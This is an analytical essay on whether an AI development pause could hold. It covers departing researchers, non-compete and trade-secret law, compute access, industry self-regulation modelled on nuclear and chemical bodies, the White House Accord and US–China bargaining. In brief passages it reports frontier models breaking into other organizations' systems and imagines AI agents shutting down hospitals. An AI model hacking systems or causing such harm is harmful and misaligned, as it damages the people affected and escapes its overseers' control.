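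Defence ministries may resist a pause because they would have to give up future weapons. The Pentagon has already shown how hard it can press a company that limits the use of its models. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. That dispute was over how the military may use AI. A pause would affect the military more directly because it would limit how good its AI could become.

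National prestige can make governments spend heavily with no prospect of profit. In 1966, at the height of the race to the Moon, NASA received more than 4% of the US federal budget. Its share fell quickly once the United States had nearly won, which suggests a government may find it easiest to stop when it can claim victory.

The nearest precedent for such a wait began in November 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. They had no treaty or inspectors, and American defence officials pressed President Eisenhower to resume testing. He declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume, but it did not. The moratorium held for almost three years, about as long as the pause in Gan's model. The Soviet Union broke it on September 1, 1961, after preparing in secret, and two months later exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

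## Researchers who leave and the companies they found

An AI researcher who dislikes a pause can leave to start another AI company, often with a billion dollars from investors, or take what they know to an existing rival. Physicists who disliked the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 had no equivalent to founding a company, because they could not start a new nuclear-armed state.

If a researcher leaves for a rival that has joined the pause, the knowledge they bring changes little until work resumes, although it may narrow the leader's advantage. A rival outside the agreement can use that knowledge immediately. A researcher who founds a new company may do more damage, because the company is not bound by the pause and adds another competitor to the race. In Gan's model of racing companies, adding a fourth company raises the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 81%.

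### Why a pause drives people out

When a company pauses, the researchers who most want to continue have the strongest reason to leave. Suppose the paused companies employ 2,000 researchers, 5% of them strongly object to the pause, and two in five of those leave (these figures are made up). Only 40 people would leave, but they would be enough to staff a new company.

The pause also improves these new companies' prospects. A new company normally has to catch up with competitors whose models keep improving, but during a pause it would only have to overtake models that have stopped. Investors who want to bet on faster AI would have few other options.

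### What a departing researcher may take

Most of the American frontier companies are based in California, where a law dating from 1872 bans non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join or found a competitor for some time after leaving a job. The current text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, voids these agreements "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions. According to the law firm WSGR, the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states since 2024, and employees can sue a company that tries to enforce one.

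The same law might even threaten a pause agreement, because it voids contracts that restrain "anyone" from a lawful business. The lawyers Perry and Howell call it one of California's two antitrust statutes. The state's supreme court softened the law for restraints between businesses in 2020, when it ruled in *Ixchel v. Biogen* that judges should apply the rule of reason to them.

Departing staff still may not take trade secrets, which is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has tried to protect. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before he left in January 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. A judge sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, but Trump pardoned him before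 he served any of it. The settlement came more than two years after the download, and a new AI company might overtake a paused one sooner than that.

Trade secret law does not cover a researcher's general skill and experience, but these are hard to separate from trade secrets. A researcher who remembers that an approach failed could save a new employer months of work without taking any files. Under a 2016 federal law, a judge cannot keep people out of a job merely because of what they know.

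Such cases are hard to win against a rival. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees, but a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit for good in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one engineer to take secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI also failed to plausibly claim that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A company that hires people for their skill and doesn't ask for files therefore seems fairly safe from such lawsuits.

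Companies sue anyway, partly because they have few other ways to protect their AI methods, lawyers say in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Apple and OpenAI are suing each other over trade secrets about devices. OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it and that Apple wants to scare others out of leaving, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple calls the countersuit a distraction.

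Economists have good evidence that people carry know-how with them when they change jobs. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut showed in a 1999 study of semiconductor patents that ideas spread locally as engineers changed employers, especially in Silicon Valley. In *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses*, Starr (2026) reviews more recent work and finds that enforceable non-competes reduce job changes, innovation and the founding of companies. Economists usually count these effects against non-competes, but during a pause, less movement of ideas would be an advantage.

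Repealing California's ban on non-competes would probably reduce departures but not end them. Michigan began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced an old antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that kept their bans. The effect was larger for specialists in narrow technical fields, a group that may include many AI researchers.

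### Four companies and their money

| Company | Where its leading founders worked | Founded | Early funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2021 | $124 million in May 2021 |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | June 2024 | $1 billion in September 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | February 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 |
| Discovery Loop | Google | August 2026 | $1.2 billion by December 2026 |

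Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI (Lercher, 2026, *7 frustrierte Ex-OpenAI-Angestellte gehen an die Börse*). They needed about two years to release their first Claude model and another year to match OpenAI's best. At that speed, a new company would pose little threat to a one-year pause but could undermine a three-year one.

Investors have since become willing to put in much more money at a much earlier stage. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence when it had about ten employees and no plan to sell anything soon. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines before it had released a product. Some researchers also return to the companies they left. Two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026.

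Discovery Loop is the company most relevant to a pause. Its founders are Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all former leaders of Google's AI work, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). They want to automate research in machine learning as well as in science and engineering. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that the company has 43 staff and has run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. That looks like an early form of the recursive self-improvement that most pause proposals aim to limit.

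Dean also writes that the company runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". He is recruiting, and he gives no figure for its compute, so the comparison is hard to judge. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has invested in the company. If Google joined a pause that did not cover companies it partly owns, it could stop its own research and still profit from Discovery Loop's work.

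Some researchers who leave AI companies would not undermine a pause. Miles Wang, for example, left OpenAI in July to start a drug discovery company, and was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation before the company had a name or product (Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*).

### Whether a newcomer could get enough compute

Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would cover about a week of Anthropic's third-quarter costs. But Anthropic spends much of its money on serving customers, which a new company doesn't have, and training alone is cheaper. Barnett's low estimate for a frontier training run is 10,000 chips, which would cost about $65 million to rent for 90 days at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Experiments and failed runs would multiply that cost, and the largest companies may use many times more chips.

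A newcomer could also wait for better methods. If it could afford only a tenth of the compute behind the paused companies' models, it would need methods ten times as efficient to match them. By the estimates Barnett cites, that improvement would take about seven to 25 months. A pause should lengthen this, because the paused companies do much of the research.

But a pause could make chips easier to get. If Anthropic gave up some of the computing it rents at short notice, the owners would look for other customers, which might include a company founded by former Anthropic staff. The need for compute would therefore probably protect a pause for about a year, but not for three years unless someone also controlled who could rent the chips.

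### How to keep researchers from continuing elsewhere

A contract cannot bind a company that has not signed it. The surest remedy is a law that covers every developer who uses more than a set amount of compute, however new the company is. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded new company with no customers would escape them. A pause law should therefore ignore revenue and require cloud hosts to check who is renting large numbers of chips. Regulators would also have to lower the compute threshold as methods improved.

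Companies could instead pay paused researchers to stay. British employers often keep departing staff on full pay for months while barring them from working for a competitor, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used non-competes of up to a year for some British staff. California allows companies to restrict what current employees do, as WSGR explains, but those employees can still resign. Paying 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's annual costs.

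A company could also pay a bonus to everyone still employed when the pause ends. This would keep undecided researchers but not a determined founder, whose one-fifth stake in a company valued at $2 billion, for example, would be worth $400 million on paper. Interesting safety research might keep more people than money would, because many of those who want to continue care about the work itself.

A paused company could also buy the newcomer and have its founders promise not to compete with it, which California allows when people sell a business. But if researchers expected a large buyout, more of them would leave to start companies.

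Limits on hiring carry more legal risk. A no-hire pact, in which employers agree not to recruit each other's staff, can be illegal even without proof that it harmed competition. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees, and the companies settled. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later agreed to pay $415 million to settle a class action by their engineers. In 2016 the department announced that it would prosecute no-hire pacts as crimes when they weren't part of a legitimate collaboration, but it has lost most of the cases that went to trial.

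Judges apply the rule of reason to a hiring limit that a lawful joint project reasonably needs. AI companies could try to defend a hiring limit as part of a pause, but only if the pause itself was lawful. California's ban on noncompetes might void the limit anyway. The ban applies to contracts that the employee never signed, and Foley's *New legislation extends California noncompete ban* (2023) says it arguably covers no-poach agreements. An antitrust exemption for a pause would therefore have to mention hiring and override state law. The exemption might backfire, because researchers who could not join a rival would have one more reason to found a company.

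### What a state can forbid

A government can impose limits on researchers that California does not allow employers to impose. It can classify their work, imprison those who reveal it, and regulate their help to foreign companies as an export. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence, and some who worked there left their jobs.

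Since the start of 2026, China has also restricted trips abroad by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By late September, the spouses and children of some executives needed permission too, even for a short trip. Officials reportedly feared that Western companies were poaching top engineers (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026)).

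Published rules that took effect on September 15 let China's government stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) adds that China's internet regulator said ordinary travellers had nothing to worry about. In April, China also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots.

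These limits would help China prevent researchers from continuing their work abroad during a pause, though it adopted them for other reasons. They may also drive some people out sooner, since Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. The United States would find it harder to adopt similar limits because its courts protect citizens' freedom to travel. In 1981, however, the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents.

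A scientist who is stopped from leaving a country keeps their skills and can use them elsewhere once allowed to go. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket expert in California, of being a communist and stopped him from leaving. By the time they let him go to China in 1955, much of his secret knowledge was out of date, but he went on to lead China's missile programme.

Spies can take secrets abroad even when researchers are barred from travelling. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that China and the United States have each accused the other of stealing AI capabilities. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data centres while setting up his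 own AI company in China. Nobody outside the two governments knows how much theft has sped up either country's work. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because there would be less to steal and weaker models to copy. That is true of new discoveries, but a pause would also give spies more time to steal existing ones.

States are much less likely than companies to face a new competitor. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, during the nuclear moratorium, but only after years of work by a government that already had reactors. Researchers unhappy with a pause between the United States and China could not create a third superpower, but they could move their company to a country outside the agreement. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want every country to join.

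### Leaving a company that will not slow down

Researchers' freedom to leave can also make companies more careful. Safety researchers who quit can testify to what they saw, and their company has to replace them in a tight labor market. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their own companies in October. They can press executives harder because a competitor would hire them.

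Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He has a commercial interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible, and non-competes or no-hire pacts would weaken it.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, but in doing so they gave OpenAI its fiercest competitor. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. OpenAI also lost people who might have argued for caution from inside. Staff who leave a reckless company do more to restrain it by joining an existing careful company than by founding a new one, because they move talent without adding another competitor.

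Employees will not always use this power to push for restraint. OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Automation may also weaken this power, because a company can more easily carry on after its cautious staff resign if AI does more of the research. It would also let a few dozen people who leave to escape a pause do more on their own.

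## Industry self-regulation: nuclear power, chemicals and AI

Companies can push one another to be careful, much as researchers who can easily find another job can push their employer. In industry self-regulation, companies voluntarily write their own rules and check that members follow them. The American nuclear industry became the standard example of success, while the chemical industry's record is much more mixed. The White House chose self-regulation for frontier AI in September 2026.

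The basic difficulty is that each company pays for its own care while the whole industry shares the benefit. A company has a reason to follow the rules only if

its share of the benefit + penalty it expects to avoid > cost of following the rules.

Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and protects $60 million of the industry's reputation, a benefit all the companies share equally. With 20 companies, each gains $3 million, so the company will skip the precaution unless it expects a penalty of more than $7 million. With five companies, each gains $12 million and no penalty is necessary. The small number of frontier AI companies therefore helps, provided that one company's disgrace hurts its rivals instead of sending them customers.

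If a shared reputation doesn't motivate companies enough, the industry can add other incentives. Inspectors from other companies know where to look for problems, and grades show every chief executive which companies are falling behind. Penalties give those companies a stronger reason to improve, and a government regulator can step in if the industry's own pressure fails.

### How nuclear utilities police one another

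In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open. Similar valves had stuck open eleven times before, but the utilities had not shared what they knew. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as obey stricter government rules. That December, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

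*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes the change in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. The Price-Anderson Act also made them share the cost of a large accident. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, thinks the utilities reacted so quickly because they finally noticed this.

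The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO's inspection teams had about 20 people each. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Teams inspected each plant every two years, spending two weeks on site and another three or four weeks on preparation and review.

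INPO graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and revealed all the grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At dinner, in front of the whole conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Claims Journal (2010) quotes one executive as saying that when INPO's CEO calls, you call him back immediately.

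The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their own plants, also charged less for sites with top INPO grades. No utility had left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

INPO paid its staff as much as the industry did, so they had less reason than Karpf's badly paid evaluators to want jobs at the companies they inspected. But the industry's money might make inspectors too friendly to the companies, a worry the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has raised about INPO.

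Peer pressure alone was not always enough. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the plant kept running for more than two years, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down in March 1987. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The National Commission presents this as the case that established INPO's power in the industry, but the plant shut down only after a regulator with the power to close it ordered it to.

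### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American reactors improved a lot after INPO began work. The National Commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year and radiation accident rates six times lower than in the 1980s. INPO's share of the credit is hard to measure because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, leaving researchers no non-members to compare. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

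Both INPO and the regulator missed one of the worst problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The lid had been about six inches thick, but in places only a lining three-eighths of an inch thick remained.

It helped INPO that safety was usually profitable. A well-run reactor breaks down less often. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, so a typical plant had roughly 50% more electricity to sell.

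### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, soon adopted it and required its members to follow codes on pollution and plant safety. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, found that they emerged only in industries that the public and the government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. Much of the public now sees AI this way.

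King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that American plants have to report to the government. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper, the Chronicle, that the sample covered 1,500 companies and that the analysis allowed for each plant's size and products (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members did reduce their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because some companies will take advantage of it.

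The trade association could expel members, but Lenox said the programme had no way to enforce its rules. The National Commission took a more favourable view, citing research that attributed the programme's success to pressure that executives of leading companies put on laggards at industry meetings. If executives did apply this pressure, King and Lenox's results suggest that it was not enough to make members clean up faster than outsiders.

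Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three ways self-regulation programmes can fail. In adverse selection, the companies with the most to hide join to gain a good reputation. In moral hazard, members reduce their efforts once they have that reputation. In free riding, companies outside the programme benefit from the better reputation that members have earned through their efforts. Adverse selection also makes a programme hard to evaluate, because members may differ from other companies before they join.

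Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They used characteristics that should not directly affect a given plant's pollution to predict which companies would join. They compared 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they found that membership made accidents about 69% less likely.

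An accident can stop production and kill a company's own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. That may explain why members reduced accidents but not pollution. If so, self-regulation works best when companies already have reason to do what it requires. The evidence is not settled, though. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate in which some researchers find voluntary programmes quite effective against pollution and others are equally convinced that they are ineffective or counterproductive.

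From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain certification from an independent body, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains. The two pollution studies use earlier data, so they do not show how well the certified programme works. Certifiers mainly examine a company's management system, but a company with good procedures can still pollute. An AI auditor who checked only that a company had a procedure for keeping a pause could likewise miss a forbidden training run.

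### How AI companies differ from utilities

| | Nuclear utilities in INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | AI companies under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Fairly strong | Strong only for a catastrophe |
| Who inspects | Experts from INPO and other utilities | No outsider had to | An auditor that each company hires |
| Comparable grades | Yes, and every chief executive sees them | No | No |
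| Penalty | Higher premiums, and perhaps loss of insurance | Expulsion, at least on paper | None |
| Regulator behind it | Can shut a plant | Enforces the law but not the codes | None with a clear power to stop training |

A catastrophe at one AI company would probably bring strict regulation for all of them, but a smaller accident might help that company's rivals. Most utilities had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, so a household that stopped trusting its utility could not switch to another. A business that stops trusting OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day. Anthropic's value rose in 2026 even though both companies' models had broken into other organizations' systems.

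Competition does not always destroy this kind of cooperation. Several US states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s, and many utilities sold their reactors to companies that had to compete. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety at those reactors did not get worse and by some measures improved. But a reactor's owner loses almost nothing if a competitor's reactor runs well, while an AI company can lose customers within months if a competitor builds a better model.

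AI companies also have more secrets to protect than nuclear operators. American reactors use a small number of known designs, so visiting inspectors learn little of commercial value to a rival. Michael Bromwich, who regulated offshore drilling, warned the National Commission that oil companies might resist a body like INPO because inspections could expose confidential technology. AI companies would have even more reason to keep a rival's engineers out, which is why Anthropic has admitted evaluators from outside the industry.

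The largest difference is that a pause would cost far more. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of 104 reactors, and its advice helped those reactors earn more. A one-year delay could cost Anthropic's shareholders about $136 billion, by the earlier estimate. When INPO gave a plant a 5, only that plant stopped, whereas a pause would stop the careful companies too. A pause is closer to Responsible Care's pollution code than to its safety code, because each company would give up money mainly for other people's benefit.

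### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum funds safety research and publishes guidance on testing and managing dangerous models. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, much as nuclear utilities share the lessons of accidents through INPO.

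However, the Forum has no public programme of inspections, grades or penalties. It could help companies agree on definitions of dangerous capabilities and tests for them. Those definitions would be useful in a pause agreement, but the Forum could not currently tell companies whether a member was complying with it.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

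1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of this is legally binding. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

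The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on board committees, which they "will aim to" convene by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

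Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and go a year without receiving a report. Meeting every deadline also would not slow a company down, as Gan pointed out about the Accord.

### The case for letting companies police themselves

Trump argues that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and has praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". If somebody misuses a model, he expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with it. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

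INPO's history supports part of this argument. The National Commission thought government inspectors would probably never match the expertise of an industry that pays much more, and saw self-policing as a way to narrow the gap. The Accord also took effect immediately, while Congress remains deadlocked over AI legislation. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the Accord a start, and its signatories left open the possibility of turning their commitments into law.

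But the National Commission insisted that self-policing should supplement government regulation and never replace it. One of its warnings came from finance, where in 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only liability, regulation and a change in the race can reduce the danger from AI.

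The task force might become the regulator that the Accord lacks. The director of national intelligence and the FTC's chair lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government can hurt a company, as its restrictions on Anthropic in June showed. But companies cannot easily predict such pressure, and a president who opposes slowing down is unlikely to use it against a company that breaks a pause.

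### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and so could gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. A company could hire as its auditor the firm that designed its safety controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. Two companies could then both fulfil the commitment even if one's audit was far more rigorous than the other's.

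Letting each AI company choose its own auditor and questions would also weaken peer pressure. INPO's grades embarrass executives because one organization inspects every plant the same way. With separate audits, a good report on one company would not show that another is doing badly. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists independence and a focus on nuclear safety "and nothing else" among five reasons it works. A body that also lobbied for the AI industry would have a harder time keeping that focus.

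The signatories could fix much of this themselves. They could have one organization assess them all, show the results to every chief executive and report serious failures to the task force, as INPO does with the nuclear regulator. The penalty would be harder to arrange, because AI companies can operate without insurance against a catastrophe, so insurers lack the leverage they have over nuclear plants. Nvidia has more leverage because it supplies so many of the chips, but it would be turning away some of its best customers, and an agreement with the other signatories to cut off a company could violate antitrust law.

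### Peer review between states

Governments also review one another's regulators, mostly without penalties. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, member states report on their reactors every three years and answer one another's questions. The United States and China are both members. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign experts to review a country's nuclear regulator if its government invites them. The United States and China both hosted such teams in 2010.

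A government can ignore the advice. In 2007 one of these teams advised Japan to clarify how its two nuclear safety bodies divided their responsibilities. The division was still unclear when the Fukushima disaster began in 2011.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has a stronger system. Experts from member countries grade each other's national laws, and the organization publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that foreign money flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6% of its GDP when the country is put on the list. Similar grades could pressure smaller countries to enforce an AI pause.

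They would probably do less to the United States or China. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on disclosing who owns private companies, but it never went on the grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, and in March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce that law against American companies.

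## How company restraint and state rivalry affect each other

A US president who wanted an AI pause with China would have to reach two agreements, one with Beijing and one with Congress and the companies at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A leader negotiates with foreign governments while also negotiating with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home, and a move that is sensible in one negotiation can be ruinous in the other.

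### What each side can get approved at home

A country's win-set is the set of international deals that would gain the necessary approval at home. Two countries can agree only on a deal in both win-sets. Approval may mean a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, but Putnam also includes the consent of groups whose cooperation the deal requires. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special say over a naval treaty. AI companies would have a say over a pause if the government needed them to carry it out.

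Suppose China will accept a three-year pause only if the United States sells it more of the advanced chips used to serve customers. In this invented example, China wants at least 2 million chips a year and the Senate would approve up to 3 million, so a deal is possible anywhere in that range. Then AI companies that dislike the pause lobby senators, and the most the Senate will approve falls to 1 million. No deal is possible, even though both leaders want one. Later, AI agents shut down hospitals in several countries. The Senate would now approve up to 4 million chips and China would accept as few as 1 million, a wider range than before the lobbying.

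According to MTS Live's *America First*, the sense that the Hugging Face breach was a warning shot helped make coordinated pacing a popular idea. An incident that Americans blamed on China could make it less popular.

A country with a large win-set is more likely to reach a deal but can end up with worse terms. If Beijing knows that the Senate would approve 4 million chips, it can hold out for nearly that many. During talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. Negotiators could use the AI companies' opposition in the same way, at the risk of getting no deal.

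Companies can also widen a government's win-set, the range of international agreements it could get approved at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States to lift its oil price controls. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted what foreigners were demanding, but needed the foreign pressure to prevail. Amodei and the employees who signed the July statement could play a similar part in a deal with China.

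Waiting may shrink the range of agreements that governments could get approved at home. Barnett lists company influence among the ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI, but thinks they could reverse that influence. He expects society's dependence on AI to be harder to reverse.

### Signing a deal and failing to deliver it

Leaders sometimes break an agreement because others at home will not carry it out, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule that protected American chemical makers, but Congress refused to change the law. Partly to reassure foreign governments after such failures, Congress created a "fast track" in 1974, under which it votes on trade deals without amending them. Congress could create a similar procedure for an agreement to pause AI.

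Suppose a US president signs a pause agreement with China, but Congress passes no law to enforce it and a company wins the right in court to keep training. Beijing would see American models improving and could not easily tell whether Washington was unable or unwilling to stop the training. Putnam notes that a government that cheats on purpose may pretend that it was unable to comply. A pause agreement could reduce this problem by taking effect only once both countries have the necessary laws in force.

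An American president already has some power over AI companies. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted twenty days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's too. But a pause would have to stop companies from training new models, not just limit who could use existing ones.

China's government can stop a company with little risk that the courts will intervene. In November 2020 it halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Companies must register chatbots and similar public services with the internet regulator. State bodies also hold small "golden shares" in some technology firms, which give them influence over important decisions.

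But the registration rules cover services for the public, not models that a company uses only internally. Beijing also relies on local officials who want growth and jobs. In 1995 China promised the United States that it would crack down on factories making pirated CDs. Many kept running, some with local protection, and China closed 15 of them the next year under threat of American sanctions.

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because it also needs many chips and a lot of power. China banned it in 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country's share of world mining fell to zero that July but was back above 20% by September. Miners can disguise their location, so many may never have stopped. A frontier training run would be harder to hide than scattered mining machines, but China might still find it easier to stop a well-known company than to find every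 secret data centre.

China has no independent legislature that could reject a pause, but the armed forces, ministries and provinces could resist one. Foreigners would also find it harder to judge which agreements could win enough domestic support in China than in America, since much of China's internal bargaining would happen in private.

### Whether restraint at home hands the lead to China

American opponents of a slowdown often argue that it would let China win. Their argument needs five premises:

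1. A pacing law would slow American companies.
2. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake them.
3. Chinese developers could keep improving without new American models to learn from.
4. They would choose to keep racing.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of racing to prevent it.

A law that worked would make the first premise true. The others are less certain.

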